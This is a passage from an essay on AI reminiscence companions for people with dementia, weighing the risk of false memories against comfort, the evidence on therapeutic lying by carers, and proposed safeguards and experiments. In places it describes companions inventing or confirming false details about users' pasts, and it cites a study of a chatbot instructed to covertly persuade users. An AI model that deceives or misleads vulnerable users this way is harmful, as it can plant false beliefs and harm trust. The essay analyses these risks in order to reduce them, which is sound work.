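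In praising MeBo, one participant compared reminiscing with it to dreaming while awake, and another said its questions made a past event feel as if it were happening. This vividness is much of the pleasure of remembering real events, but it could also make an event that never happened harder to recognise as imagined.

Researchers could use Alex's invented biography to test the companion directly. With the biography kept out of the companion's notes, an actor playing Alex could make 40 claims that match it and 40 that contradict it. Researchers could then count how often the companion confirmed each kind of claim, added to it, and saved it as fact. If it saved 36 of the true claims and 34 of the false ones, its notes would be almost useless for telling them apart. This test would measure how much of the risk comes from the companion, without exposing anyone with dementia to false suggestions.

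Speaking Memories has had trials closer to its intended use. Zhao and colleagues developed it with dementia-care experts, older adults, people with dementia and their carers, and tried it in real care settings. The robot replied in under six seconds, and participants and carers gave positive feedback. The researchers evaluated the system's speed and stability, the coherence of its conversations, and how usable and engaging people found it, but they do not list the accuracy of people's recollections as an outcome.

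They also developed automatic measures of engagement, based on what people say and how they behave, and checked them against human ratings. A person can be just as engaged in a false story as in a true one. Zhao and colleagues hope to use data from such measures to improve the system. If engagement were the only goal, the robot might learn to encourage whichever stories people enjoy telling. Some facts can be checked against the carers' profile, but few profiles will cover a person's childhood in detail.

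*Eye2Recall* (2025) describes a system that combines a language model with eye tracking while people reminisce about photographs. Twelve people aged 60 and over tried it, and the researchers evaluated its usability, the effort it required and the users' experience. Short tests like this are common. A 2026 review by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that studies of such systems often cover a single session and judge the systems mainly by how smoothly the conversation flows or how many stories people tell.

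Companions could avoid repeating errors by storing nothing, but users may not want that. The older adults who helped design MeBo saw a system as a companion if it remembered them and as a tool if it kept starting afresh. People with early-stage dementia who tried another system, MindTalker, wanted its conversations to be more consistent and more personal. Developers who respond to these wishes will probably store more about each user, including more of what the user has misremembered.

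## When comfort conflicts with accuracy in dementia care

Carers had to decide how to respond to false recollections long before there were AI companions that store them. Over several decades, dementia care moved from correcting people towards responding to their feelings and talking with them about the past. Many carers also came to accept that they would sometimes lie. Their reasons may not apply to software, which usually has less information about the person and can't monitor what she does after the conversation.

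### From correction to conversation

In reality orientation, a carer guides a person with dementia back to the facts, especially the date, the time and the place, sometimes with evidence such as a photograph album. The main criticism is that constant contradiction causes needless distress. Kirtley and Williamson (2016) describe reality orientation and other approaches in *What is Truth?*, the report of an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity. Two of the inquiry's 21 panel members had dementia.

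One of their examples is a care-home resident they call Nora, who asked where her late husband, John, was. Staff took her to her room and used photographs to talk her through his life, including his funeral, which she had attended. Nora grieved, but she also felt some relief because she could stop searching for him. Hearing the truth helped her, perhaps partly because someone had time to stay with her afterwards.

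Validation starts instead from what the person feels. Naomi Feil created the method in the 1960s, and according to *Effectiveness of the Validation Method in Work Satisfaction and Motivation*, its main aim is to help carers reach the inner reality of a disoriented person. A carer might say to Nora, "You're missing John." But people use "validation" for two different practices. Kirtley and Williamson describe a validating carer as agreeing with everything the person says, whereas proponents of the therapy argue that it rests on truth. A carer who agrees with everything could also tell Nora that John will be home soon.

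A carer using reminiscence might ask Nora how she and John met. The carer doesn't have to say whether John is alive, and the conversation may give Nora some of the closeness she was looking for.

### What the trials measured

Reality orientation has some support from controlled trials, despite its reputation. *Cognitive and psychosocial interventions* describes a review from 2000 of six randomised trials with 125 participants. The treated groups did better on measures of cognition and behaviour, but might need a continuing programme to keep the benefit. A meta-analysis, *Nonpharmacological Interventions for People with Dementia*, also reports a moderate effect on cognition.

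The results for validation are weaker. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about non-pharmacological interventions* summarises a 2003 review of three randomised trials with 116 participants. In one, people who received validation for six weeks scored about six points better on a measure of behaviour than people who received usual care. In another, people who received validation scored about four points better on a measure of depression after a year than people who received ordinary social contact (P = 0.04). No other comparison showed a significant difference. The depression result is more relevant because both groups had company, but with several comparisons it could easily be due to chance. The trials were also too small to show that validation doesn't work.

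Researchers have tested reminiscence much more thoroughly. Cochrane's *Reminiscence therapy for dementia* (2018) covers 22 trials with 1,972 participants, most with mild or moderate dementia. The table gives its main end-of-treatment results as standardised mean differences, which are on much the same scale as Hedges' g. Positive figures favour reminiscence.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval | Studies (people) |
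|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life, all settings | 0.11 | −0.12 to 0.33 | 8 (1,060) |
| Quality of life, care homes only | 0.46 | 0.18 to 0.75 | 3 (193) |
| Cognition | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.23 | 14 (1,219) |
| Communication | 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.97 | 6 (249) |
| Depressed mood, individual sessions only | 0.41 | 0.06 to 0.76 | 4 (131) |

A difference of 0.11 means that someone who had reminiscence has about a 53% chance of doing better than someone who hadn't. For communication, the chance is about 64%. The communication benefit was still present weeks to months later, but most of the overall cognitive benefit had gone. Relatives who joined the sessions in two large studies may have become slightly more anxious, though the interval for that result includes zero.

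Later reviews differ on the size of the benefit. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* found 15 studies of reminiscence and quality of life, of which six reported a significant improvement and eight did not. Huang and Ye (2025), in *Effects of Reminiscence Therapy on Cognitive Function in Older Adults*, pooled 14 trials and found a significant improvement in cognition.

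*Reminiscence Therapy Delivery Formats for Older Adults With Dementia* (Pu and Zhang, 2025) reports much larger effects from 53 trials. Compared with usual care, the improvement in cognition was 0.94 for group reminiscence, 1.08 for individual sessions and 2.31 for digital reminiscence. Adding indirect comparisons between treatments raised the digital figure to 5.02. An effect that large would put almost everyone who had digital reminiscence ahead of almost everyone who had usual care, which is hard to believe when Cochrane's estimate for cognition was 0.11. Publication bias, which Pu and Zhang acknowledge is possible, may explain part of the gap. The review's ranking is therefore poor evidence that software delivers reminiscence therapy better than people do, and digital reminiscence need not involve AI.

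None of these reviews lists false memories among its outcomes, and no controlled trial of reminiscence or validation appears to have measured them. Cochrane found no evidence that reminiscence harmed people with dementia, but trials that never checked whether participants' stories were true could not have detected false memories. The trials also don't show whether the benefits depend on leaving mistakes uncorrected. People who put comfort first can cite these trials for some small benefits of reminiscence, but not as evidence that it leaves memory unharmed.

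### How often staff lie

*An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) documented lies as staff told them on two hospital wards in north-east England for people with moderate to severe dementia. The lead researcher worked shifts there as a nurse and, in 338 hours, recorded 250 lies by 63 members of staff, or about three every four hours. She could record only what happened near her, so the total was probably higher.

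However, the study counted anything short of the whole truth as a lie. The total included a healthcare assistant's joke that her job was to sit with "you lovely young ladies", although the patient laughed and nobody was deceived. But the largest of the study's six categories was blatant lies, such as telling a patient that his mother was at home. Staff had not written any of these into a care plan beforehand.

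Other figures rely on what people admit. In *Therapeutic lying in dementia care* (2013), 20 of about 29 respondents (69%) said they had lied to someone who lacked mental capacity because they thought it was in the person's best interests. One expert on Kirtley and Williamson's panel said 98% of professional carers regularly use untruths, but that figure was not a finding of the inquiry.

Caregivers also lie for reasons other than comfort. Brazilian speech and language therapists surveyed for *Therapeutic lying* said they lied to calm patients, but also to get them to take medicine and to stop them from leaving the building. *Care That Matters*, a 2026 study of nursing homes, describes staff who mixed medicine into yogurt without telling residents. Staff also made up calming stories using facts from residents' lives. When one woman dressed to go out and asked for her husband, who had died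 years earlier, they told her he was at the cottage with their son. Some staff said they had no choice but to continue the lie because families had hidden the truth first.

Murray and colleagues conclude that lies worked when staff used them to meet the patient's needs, and were far less likely to work when used to save time. One nurse kindly offered a patient "a little drink" that contained paracetamol, and the patient drank it. Another nurse, obviously irritated, claimed that a patient's daughter had phoned to say her mother must take her painkillers. The patient let the nurse put the tablets in her mouth but later spat them out.

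This pattern is plausible, but the researchers judged both the motive and the outcome, and they judged the outcome mostly from the patient's immediate reaction. They also didn't compare lies with truthful replies given just as kindly. Kindness may explain most of the effect, in which case the nurse might have succeeded with "Here's something for your pain."

### What people with dementia and their advisers accept

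*The use of therapeutic untruths by learning disability nursing students* reports that opponents of lying call it a betrayal of trust or even a form of abuse, while defenders say the duty to prevent harm sometimes requires it. The Institute of Public Health's *Therapeutic lying and approaches to dementia care in Ireland* found that ethical and practice codes forbid all lying to patients, but that health professionals, unpaid carers and people with dementia accept some lies.

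More recent guidance tends to set conditions on lying instead of forbidding it altogether. Kirtley and Williamson's panel advised carers to start as close to the whole truth as possible and move away from it only to prevent unnecessary distress. It reserved blatant lies for extreme circumstances in which someone might come to physical or psychological harm. Guidelines for paid carers by Ian James and colleagues, which appear in FutureLearn's *Guidelines on therapeutic lying*, require a lie to be in the person's best interests. They also call for carers to assess the person's mental capacity beforehand, communicate with the family, and have a written policy for sensitive matters such as medication. Alzheimers NZ's *When someone asks for Mum* is more relaxed, and suggests that joining the person's reality for a while is sometimes the kindest response.

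People with dementia have given similar answers. In interviews for *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?* (Day, James and colleagues, 2011), they thought lies acceptable if told in their best interests, which depended partly on whether the person would be aware of the lie and why the carer told it. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected deliberate lies meant to deceive, but in some circumstances participants accepted a "good lie" from a carer who knew the person and wanted to spare them distress.

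The Institute of Public Health's *Should I Lie*, which appears to describe the same focus groups, reports that some of the people with dementia thought lying was never acceptable. Their guiding principle was that carers should treat them as human beings equal to everyone else. There were too few participants to tell how common each view is. The participants could still discuss the question, so their views may not represent those of people with more advanced dementia, whom staff on the wards were lying to. Kirtley and Williamson suggest asking people early about truth-telling and recording their wishes, but warn that opinions can change as the illness progresses.

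### Four ways to answer a false statement

Suppose a man says that his friend is coming to tea, and his carer knows nobody is coming. She could acknowledge the feeling by saying, "You enjoy seeing him." She could say nothing about it and put the kettle on. She could agree that the friend is coming, or she could also add that he will arrive at about three and they will all have tea together.

Only the last two replies are false. Kirtley and Williamson would call the invented arrival time a lie, and the panel thought lying was unnecessary here and morally wrong in most cases. They allow a carer to "go along with" the man's belief, which means exploring it without confirming or denying it.

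Kirtley and Williamson's own example shows how hard this is. When Nora asks whether John is still at work, the carer replies that it's only half past two, so that makes sense, and adds that he's a hard worker. Nora could reasonably conclude that her husband is alive. Kirtley and Williamson treat this as going along because Nora mentioned work first. If the carer had mentioned it first, they would call it a lie. Who spoke first may matter morally, but Nora hears much the same false information either way. In healthy adults, at least, confirmation strengthens even details that people invented themselves.

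Staying silent is also harder for an AI companion than for a carer. A carer can pour the tea or hold the man's hand, and he may not notice that she hasn't answered. A companion normally has to produce words at every turn, so the closest it can get to silence is a neutral phrase such as "I see", which he may take as agreement.

### Does permission for a carer cover a companion?

The people Casey and colleagues consulted accepted "good lies" only from someone who knew the person. *Telling a good or white lie*, an account of the same research, adds that some unpaid carers would also accept them from health professionals who knew the person and considered the family's wishes. A companion may have a profile with the names of Nora's children and the date of her wedding. This falls well short of what participants probably meant by knowing someone, and it could make matters worse. Nursing-home staff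 used this kind of information to make their false stories convincing.

Even people who see a patient every day can struggle to find the fact that explains the patient's distress. Kirtley and Williamson describe a care-home resident who refused to get up in the morning and heard the voices of "gangsters". Her family explained that years earlier, young drug dealers in the flat above had burned her out of her home. Staff had been gathering outside her door to discuss her care, much as a gang might. They began going in one at a time and spending time with her before asking her to do anything, and the voices eventually diminished. An AI companion would have left the cause of the voices in place whether it agreed with her about the gangsters or told her they weren't real.

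Carers also have to judge whether distress is helpful. Nora's grief at hearing about the funeral was painful but seems to have helped her, while on another day the same news might only hurt. A companion can analyse her words, and some systems also analyse her face, but neither reliably shows whether she needs to grieve or to stop, and the companion can't hold her if it misjudges. Kirtley and Williamson advise families and staff to give consistent answers because conflicting ones cause confusion. If Nora's daughter has gently told her that John is dead and the companion then says he is at work, Nora has a new reason to distrust one of them.

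The comparison between carers and AI companions is less one-sided on accountability. Under the guidelines by James and colleagues, carers should record and justify their lies, but on the wards many lies were spontaneous and some were almost automatic. A companion can keep an exact record of every reply, which no ward does. Relatives who read it could find a harmful pattern, and could correct it if they had the power to change the system. But the record wouldn't show that anyone had assessed Nora's mental capacity or decided that a particular lie was in her interests.

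The biggest difference between an AI companion and a human carer is scale. If 20,000 people each ask a companion five questions a day about absent relatives, and it invents an answer to 2% of those questions, it gives 2,000 false answers a day. A nurse can usually see when her lie has upset someone, but nobody would witness most of the companion's false answers. A developer could also correct a bad instruction for all 20,000 users overnight, which is impossible with thousands of carers. But the same instruction would apply to people who want comfort and people who would rather know the truth.

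An approach called Specialised Early Care for Alzheimer's tells carers never to contradict the person they care for. Kirtley and Williamson's panel rejected it as too rigid because it did not allow for telling the truth when someone needed to hear it. An AI companion whose developers instruct it always to affirm its users follows nearly the same rule.

### A patient machine and a hurried carer

Defenders of companions can reply that this compares software with an ideal carer. When a patient on the wards asked a pharmacist for help, someone told him to wait two minutes, then left and didn't come back. Another patient shouted that he had been there since 1985, and a staff member answered, "Ditto." A companion can answer the same question repeatedly, at any hour, without irritation.

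An AI companion may also spare relatives some of the strain of going along with false beliefs. One woman told the inquiry that doing so was the only way to keep her mother calm, but that it damaged her own mental health: "all of your life becomes untrue." A companion has no life of its own to deny, so it would not be harmed in this way. If it can keep someone calm for an hour, her daughter may be kinder to her afterwards.

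This is a strong argument for giving people company, and perhaps a decisive one for someone who would otherwise be alone all evening, but it is a weaker argument for letting the companion lie. Many human lies come from a lack of time, whereas a companion can ask about John for as long as Nora wants to talk, without saying that he is at work.

An AI companion cannot provide some of what comforts people with dementia. The Alzheimer's Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* gives the example of a former bed-and-breakfast owner, now in residential care, who asks whether she should set the table for the guests. A carer can hand her the cutlery, giving her something useful to do without deceiving her, but an AI companion can only talk about setting the table. *Alzheimer's disease*, an article on ethics and the medical humanities, says that people in advanced stages often still sense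 whether a speaker is authentic. If so, a kind sentence from a machine may not comfort them the way the same sentence from a nurse would, though none of these studies made that comparison.

### Errors that people act on

A mistaken story about a picnic seldom matters to anyone else, but some false memories lead people to act on them. El Haj and colleagues write that a patient may pay for something she wrongly remembers ordering, refuse to pay because she wrongly remembers having paid already, or accuse her family of stealing money she wrongly remembers hiding.

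It can be just as harmful to dismiss a true memory as to accept a false one. The table compares the two mistakes.

| What the person says | Harm if it is false and others accept it | Harm if it is true and others dismiss it | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We had a picnic by the river" | Usually little | She doubts a good memory | Relatives, photographs |
| "I've taken my tablets" | She misses a dose | She takes a second dose | A pill box, a carer's record |
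| "I still owe the builder" | She pays twice | A debt goes unpaid | Bank statements, an invoice |
| "My son took my purse" | She may lose her son's company | The theft continues | A search, bank records |
| "He hurt me" | An innocent person faces an accusation | The abuse continues | A doctor, trained investigators |

A high rate of false memories doesn't justify ignoring accusations of theft. Suppose 95% of the theft accusations made by an AI companion's users are false. A system that treated every accusation as a symptom would be right 19 times out of 20, but it would ignore 50 real thefts for every 1,000 accusations.

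Kirtley and Williamson suggest that a daughter whose mother accuses her of taking her shoes might find them, return them and apologise, although she did nothing wrong. This repairs the relationship with little effort. An AI companion can't look for the shoes, and responding with sympathy instead would support the mother's accusation against the person best placed to help. If the companion also saves the complaint as a fact, it may bring up the supposed theft again after the mother has forgotten it.

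Abuse allegations are much harder. People with dementia told the inquiry, "Don't assume it's the dementia talking." One witness said that her mother, who had dementia, phoned in distress, said that her husband had abused her, and begged to be taken to safety. The daughter took time to think, rang her father and concluded that her mother needed a doctor. No evidence of abuse emerged. But she had rung the man her mother accused, and if he had been violent, the call could have put her mother in more danger.

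A false accusation may also be a sign of something that needs attention. Kirtley and Williamson describe a person who shouts that a carer is hurting them when the carer has only opened the door, and suggest that the cause may be chronic pain or dehydration. They also warn that arguing with suspicious beliefs of any kind can make the suspicion worse, and that going along with them doesn't help the person.

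A companion's leading questions can harm an innocent person, but they can also help a guilty one by undermining a true allegation. Suppose a woman says that a care worker pushed her, and the companion replies sympathetically, "That's awful. Did he push you against the wall?" She may then add the wall to her account, even if the push happened exactly as she first said. If the case came to court, a lawyer could find the exchange in the companion's records and use it to discredit everything else she remembered.

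A companion often can't determine from a person's words alone which kind of memory they are describing. It lacks facts such as whether the tablets are still in the box or whether the family is arguing over a will. A story about who owned the family home in 1962 may be nostalgia or evidence in that argument. The risk can also change after the conversation ends. Kirtley and Williamson ask whether a man who expects a friend to tea will forget and have a good day, or spend the afternoon angry and confused because nobody came.

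They also describe a man who had to give up his driving licence after his diagnosis. He said that the police had stopped him and taken it for no good reason, a version that may have protected his self-esteem. A companion might reply that this sounded unfair and that he must have been a good driver. The remark probably does no harm if he no longer has a car, but it could encourage him to drive if he can still get to his keys.

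## What a companion can say about a memory it cannot check

Joan, the woman with mild Alzheimer's disease in the invented conversation, says the old photograph shows Scarborough, and neither her companion nor her family knows whether she is right. The companion could confirm the story, correct it, respond to how she seems to feel, or ask her a question.

### Four replies to Joan

A confirming reply would be, "Yes, that's Scarborough, where you went every summer." The companion would be claiming knowledge it doesn't have. In healthy witnesses, this kind of confirmation made invented answers more likely to return as false memories, and it could do the same to Joan if she retains it. The reply does no harm if she really did go to Scarborough, but the companion can't check that.

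The companion might correct Joan by saying, "I don't think so, Joan. You grew up in Leeds." This is just as much a guess, because children from Leeds also went to the seaside. Joan might abandon a true memory or invent something to defend a false one. The therapists in Granada who reduced confabulation had proof of what was true. If Joan's sister Maureen can identify the place, the companion could say, "Maureen says this is Roundhay Park." That gives Joan the right answer without making Scarborough more familiar.

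The companion could acknowledge the feeling by saying, "You sound happy when you talk about your dad." This neither confirms nor disputes the place, although "happy" is a guess, and Joan may take the warm tone as agreement. It also doesn't answer her if she asks, "It is Scarborough, isn't it?" A truthful answer would be, "I don't know where it was taken, but I'd like to hear about it."

The companion could ask Joan, "What comes to mind when you look at it?", which is an open question that adds no details. Its earlier question, "What did the water feel like?", sounds equally open but assumes that she went into the sea. Even the neutral question has a risk, because it invites her to picture a scene that may never have happened. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that corrections worked less well when people had thought of reasons to support the false information. It dealt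 with beliefs and attitudes, but Joan might also be harder to correct after spending twenty minutes explaining why the wall must be in Scarborough.

The safest everyday reply may combine the last two and keep to the picture: "It's nice looking at this with you. What do you notice in it?" Joan can talk about the dresses and the wall without having to remember anything, and can still mention Scarborough if she wants to. This advice rests on indirect evidence, since no experiment appears to have compared the four replies in people with dementia.

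### What interviewers do, and what Joan could manage

Police interviewers face a similar problem, because they did not see the event either. A good interviewer starts by asking the witness to describe everything in their own words, then follows up on things the witness has mentioned. The interviewer leaves specific questions until late, avoids questions that assume an unconfirmed fact, and tells the witness that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. A companion could follow all of these rules. If Joan mentions her father, it could ask about him, but it should not be the first to mention a bucket.

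Huan and colleagues found an age difference in suggestibility on recognition tests, but not reliably on recall tests, which gives some support for asking older people open questions. But open questions are harder to answer. Someone who struggles to find words may say nothing to "Tell me about your childhood", which is one reason carers often offer simple choices instead. "Was it summer or winter?" is easier, but it limits Joan to two answers and encourages her to guess. A companion could start with the open question and offer a choice only about something they can both check, such as which photograph to look at next.

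Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that only asked questions and another that gave one sentence per turn. Their 24 participants, aged 18 to 44, wrote short paragraphs with these and other systems, then tried to recall what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, average recall was 0.38 with an ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 with the one that asked questions, and 0.88 after writing alone. Both restricted chatbots also made people better at recognising their own sentences. A companion that says less might therefore help Joan tell which words were hers.

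Both chatbots also increased people's workload and frustration. One participant who already knew what they wanted to argue was annoyed to get more questions instead of supporting information. Extra mental effort is harder on someone with dementia, and an hour of questions could feel like a test. The companion could use its turn for something that makes no claim about Joan's past, such as a song or a comment on the weather.

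Asking Joan for her own version before the companion replies may not protect her memory. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* reports that testing people's memory after the event did not reliably change the misinformation effect, contrary to earlier findings. Her early account would still be useful as a record of what she said at that point.

Interviewers also want to question a witness as few times as possible, but people reminisce for pleasure and return to favourite stories. Even if a companion words its question about Scarborough perfectly, asking it every afternoon makes Scarborough more familiar.

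### How well warnings work

A companion could also warn Joan that it makes mistakes. The fifty-year meta-analysis found that warnings given after misinformation significantly reduced its effect. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) estimated the size of this reduction in more detail by pooling 25 papers in which researchers warned people just before the memory test.

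Blank and Launay measured the effect with odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the chance that someone gives it divided by the chance that they don't, and the odds ratio is the odds for misled people divided by the odds for controls. A ratio of 1 means the misinformation had no effect. For accepting a false detail, the ratio was 4.84 without a warning and 2.10 with one. If 10% of controls reported the detail, these ratios imply that about 35% of misled people would report it without a warning and 19% with one. The warning would cut the increase from 25 percentage points to 9. Blank and Launay say that warnings reduced the effect to 43% of its original size, but they got this figure by dividing one odds ratio by the other. That understates the benefit, because a ratio of 1 means no effect.

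The most effective warnings seem to be those that explained why the researchers had included false information, though only three studies tested this. Naming the wrong detail almost eliminated the effect of the false information in one experiment, but a moderate effect remained in another. A companion could name its own additions if it kept track of them: "I brought up the buckets. You hadn't mentioned any."

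These results are of limited use for Joan because they come from students and, in three papers, children. The researchers also gave the warning immediately before the test, whereas nobody knows when Joan's daughter will next ask about her childhood.

Warnings may also help least when people tell a story in their own words. Blank and Launay found that the effect of misinformation remaining after a warning was larger on recall tests than on recognition tests, though they caution that this could be a chance result. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, Smołka and Rubínová (2026) showed 309 people four similar videos of surveillance missions. The participants then heard an inaccurate description of the first mission. A general warning reduced their acceptance of the errors on a recognition test, but not when they recalled the mission freely or in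 answer to cues.

That experiment also resembles Joan's situation because she is describing one of many similar summers. People found it harder to resist a false detail from one of the other missions than an entirely new one. If Joan's family went to the coast in some years and stayed in Leeds in others, she could easily connect a real memory of a beach with the wrong photograph, and a warning about invented details would not help her much.

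Warnings given before misinformation tend to work better. Higham et al. (2017) call them very effective and suggest that people who expect errors can spot them as they appear. To benefit, Joan would have to remember the warning throughout the conversation and know enough about her childhood to recognise an error.

Warnings can also lead people to reject true memories. Smołka and Rubínová describe earlier experiments in which warned participants rejected accurate details because an untrustworthy source had mentioned them. Joan may already doubt her memory. If the companion keeps telling her not to rely on what it says, she could start to doubt the true stories her family has given it.

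### When the warning fades and the claim stays

Coane, Huff and Hutchison tested younger and older adults on word lists and found that warning them about the missing theme word reduced false recognition of it. The older adults could therefore use a warning at least for a short time, but whether they could still use it several days later is a separate question.

In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) showed health claims to 32 people aged 18 to 25 and 32 people aged 71 to 86. One claim was that corn chips contain twice as much fat as potato chips. The word "true" or "false" followed each claim. Participants saw some labeled claims once and others three times. Half of each age group took a memory test after 30 minutes, and the other half after three days.

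After 30 minutes, repetition helped the older group. They mistook 28% of the claims labeled false for true if they had seen them once, and 17% if they had seen them three times. After three days, those figures were 28% and 40%, so the extra warnings had made mistakes more likely. Repetition still helped younger adults after three days, reducing their errors from 24% to 14%.

Skurnik and colleagues attribute this to people forgetting the labels faster than the claims lose their familiarity. The older adults had clearly learned the labels, because repetition helped them at first. Three days later they had forgotten many of the labels, and the claims seemed true because they still felt familiar. In a second experiment, participants saw some claims twice with question marks before learning on the third showing that they were false. Twenty minutes later, older adults called 35% of these claims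 true, compared with 24% of false claims they had seen only once. This resembles a companion talking about Scarborough for a week and then saying it had been wrong.

The three-day result comes from a small group of healthy older people, and later work suggests that repeating a false claim does not usually backfire. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that corrections of fictional news worked better when they reminded readers of the original false information. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) describe research in which an explicit "false" label eliminated the effect of repetition on belief, while a vaguer label saying that fact-checkers disputed the claim had little effect. They add that labels about a source's reliability may help only if people recall them when judging the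 claim.

Age may make corrections less effective mainly very late in life. *The Influence of Age on the Effectiveness of Misinformation Retractions* (2026) found no significant effect of age among 259 people aged 21 to 79 tested online, after accounting for how well they had taken in the material. But among 143 people aged 56 to 92 tested in person, corrections became less effective in advanced old age.

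A warning can therefore help an older person who remembers it. Joan's main difficulty is remembering recent information, and the patients with mild Alzheimer's disease in Mitchell and colleagues' study seem to have forgotten "false" labels within one experimental session. Someone with MCI might remember a warning for longer, particularly if it stays on the screen. For people with more severe memory loss, a safeguard has to work even if they forget it completely.

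### Safeguards that do not depend on Joan's memory

The first such safeguard is a life history that people who know Joan have checked. It should record how each of them knows. If the holidays happened, Maureen was there, while Joan's daughter may only have heard about them from Joan. A companion could then talk freely about the facts several people agree on and avoid guessing about the rest.

Relatives' accounts can also be unreliable. Maureen is presumably old too, and she and Joan may remember the same summer differently. A son who expects to inherit the house may prefer an account in which his mother never promised it to his sister. The companion could store conflicting accounts side by side and prevent relatives from deleting Joan's own words. It could also tell the family that the accounts conflict, if Joan has agreed to that.

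The second safeguard is to improve the notes that the companion keeps. Instead of a single sentence about Joan's summers, a more careful record would separate the details:

| Detail | Who mentioned it first | Status | What the companion may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph shows Joan and Maureen | Daughter | Family confirms | Mention it |
| Scarborough, every summer | Joan | Unconfirmed | Listen if Joan raises it |
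| Buckets | Companion | Invented | Never raise it |
| Maureen dropped her bucket | Joan, after the companion mentioned buckets | Unconfirmed, possibly suggested | Listen if Joan raises it |

The system can fill in most of the second column from its own transcript, so Joan doesn't need to remember who said what. If her daughter later adds Scarborough to the profile because she read it in a report, the record would also show that the story came from Joan's earlier conversations with the system. The system still has to recognise that "pail" and "bucket" mean the same thing, and speech recognition may mishear Joan. Researchers would need to measure how often such records are wrong.

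The third is to limit the details that a companion can add. A second program could compare each reply with Joan's words and the confirmed profile before the companion speaks, and block anything about her past that appears in neither. Suppose a companion gives 100 replies a day and 20 contain an invented detail. A check that catches 90% of them would cut that to two a day, or about 60 a month. The check won't catch errors that Joan introduces, and if the profile is wrong, it will approve the same mistake every time.

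AI-altered photographs of the past need an even stricter rule. It would be safer to leave them out of reminiscence unless a family has a particular reason to want one. A label printed across the picture would at least be there whenever Joan looks at it.

The companion's last safeguard is to pass claims about medicine, money or abuse to a person. If Joan says she has taken her tablets, the companion could contact her carer, Sarah, and tell Joan, "I can't tell from here. I'm asking Sarah to check before you take any more." If Joan alleges abuse, it should record her exact words, avoid suggesting any details, and alert someone other than the person she accused. This requires choosing a second contact in advance, preferably from outside the household.

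Money deserves this treatment partly because older people may judge trustworthiness by how familiar someone seems. *Spot the Scam* (2026) suggests that this habit could make them more vulnerable to scams. A fraudster who calls every week becomes familiar, so the companion would be unwise to settle the matter by asking Joan whether she trusts him.

Referral works only if someone responds to it. If Sarah receives 15 alerts a day about tablets Joan has already taken, she may ignore the one that matters. A dispenser that records when it opens could reduce the false alarms, although it can't show that Joan swallowed the tablets.

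All of these safeguards reduce privacy somewhat. Joan may tell the companion things she would never tell her daughter, including complaints about her daughter. The system could send relatives a single question, such as "Do you know where this picture was taken?", without sharing the conversation. People with MCI can often decide what they want shared, and it would be best to ask them before their illness makes the decision harder.

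A companion that said "I cannot verify this" after every sentence about someone's father would spoil the conversation. When Joan recalls something like a picnic, the companion can usually just record in its notes that the memory is unverified. It can say "I don't know" when she asks directly or is about to act on the memory.

### Real photographs and places

People often remember better in the setting where they learned something, which psychologists call the context reinstatement effect. *Context reinstatement effects in younger and older adults' memory* (2026) pooled 33 studies with 2,177 participants and found an average benefit of 0.32 (Hedges' g), or roughly a 59% chance that someone in the original context remembers more than someone in a different one. Older adults benefited as much as younger ones, although 72% of the studies found their memory was worse overall.

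Real photographs and places are therefore promising prompts. They support memory at the moment of recall, whereas a warning is one more thing to remember. Seeing the original scenes again also helped Guo and colleagues' older participants correct some of their errors. So a companion might show Joan a dated photograph of her old street in Leeds, from her family or a local archive, and ask what she notices.

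The picture has to come from Joan's own past, and someone has to know that it does. A postcard of Scarborough would give her a detailed image of a beach whether or not she had ever been there. Photographs of cities often prompted A.R. to tell stories about journeys she had never made. The family's picture of the low wall is genuine, but it can't restore a known context until someone finds out where the wall was.

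The meta-analysis compared healthy age groups, so its average doesn't show that people with Alzheimer's disease benefit equally. A patient who has lost the link between an event and its setting may get little from seeing the setting again. A real photograph can also bring back grief.

### What the law covers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). Under the Act's preamble, providers should also take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if a system is meant for them.

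Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label with 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy and conceal that aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When participants also read the chatbot's purpose and instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. People probably learned little from the label alone, since nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

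The result concerns attitudes to a policy rather than memories, but it suggests that telling Joan "I am an AI" would do little to stop her from accepting a false detail. A more useful notice might be "I sometimes guess about your past, and I can't check", though she would still have to remember it. Even among the healthy adults, 29.5% of those who had seen no label later remembered seeing one.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned systems that exploit a person's age or disability in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could plausibly cover a companion that used a false memory to sell something to a person with dementia, but it would almost certainly not cover an invented bucket. Laws on companions that took effect in New York in November 2025 and California in January 2026 deal mainly with telling users that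 the companion isn't human and responding when they talk about suicide. None of these rules sets a standard for how accurately a companion must describe its user's past.

### An experiment that could settle the main uncertainty

Researchers still need to find out whether a companion's remarks produce lasting false memories in people with memory loss, and whether a more restrained companion avoids the problem. They could test this without involving anyone's childhood memories. A study might include 90 healthy older adults, 90 people with MCI and 90 with mild Alzheimer's disease, all able to consent.

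Each participant would spend an hour at a research centre potting a herb, choosing some music and having tea. A camera would record the visit, so the truth would be known. The researchers would choose 12 harmless details in advance, such as the colour of the watering can. Over the next five days, everyone would have a short daily conversation about the visit. Within each diagnostic group, chance would assign 30 people to each type of conversation partner:

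- a companion that mentions false versions of some details,
- a human visitor who follows the same script,
- a restrained companion that asks open questions and uses only the participant's own words.

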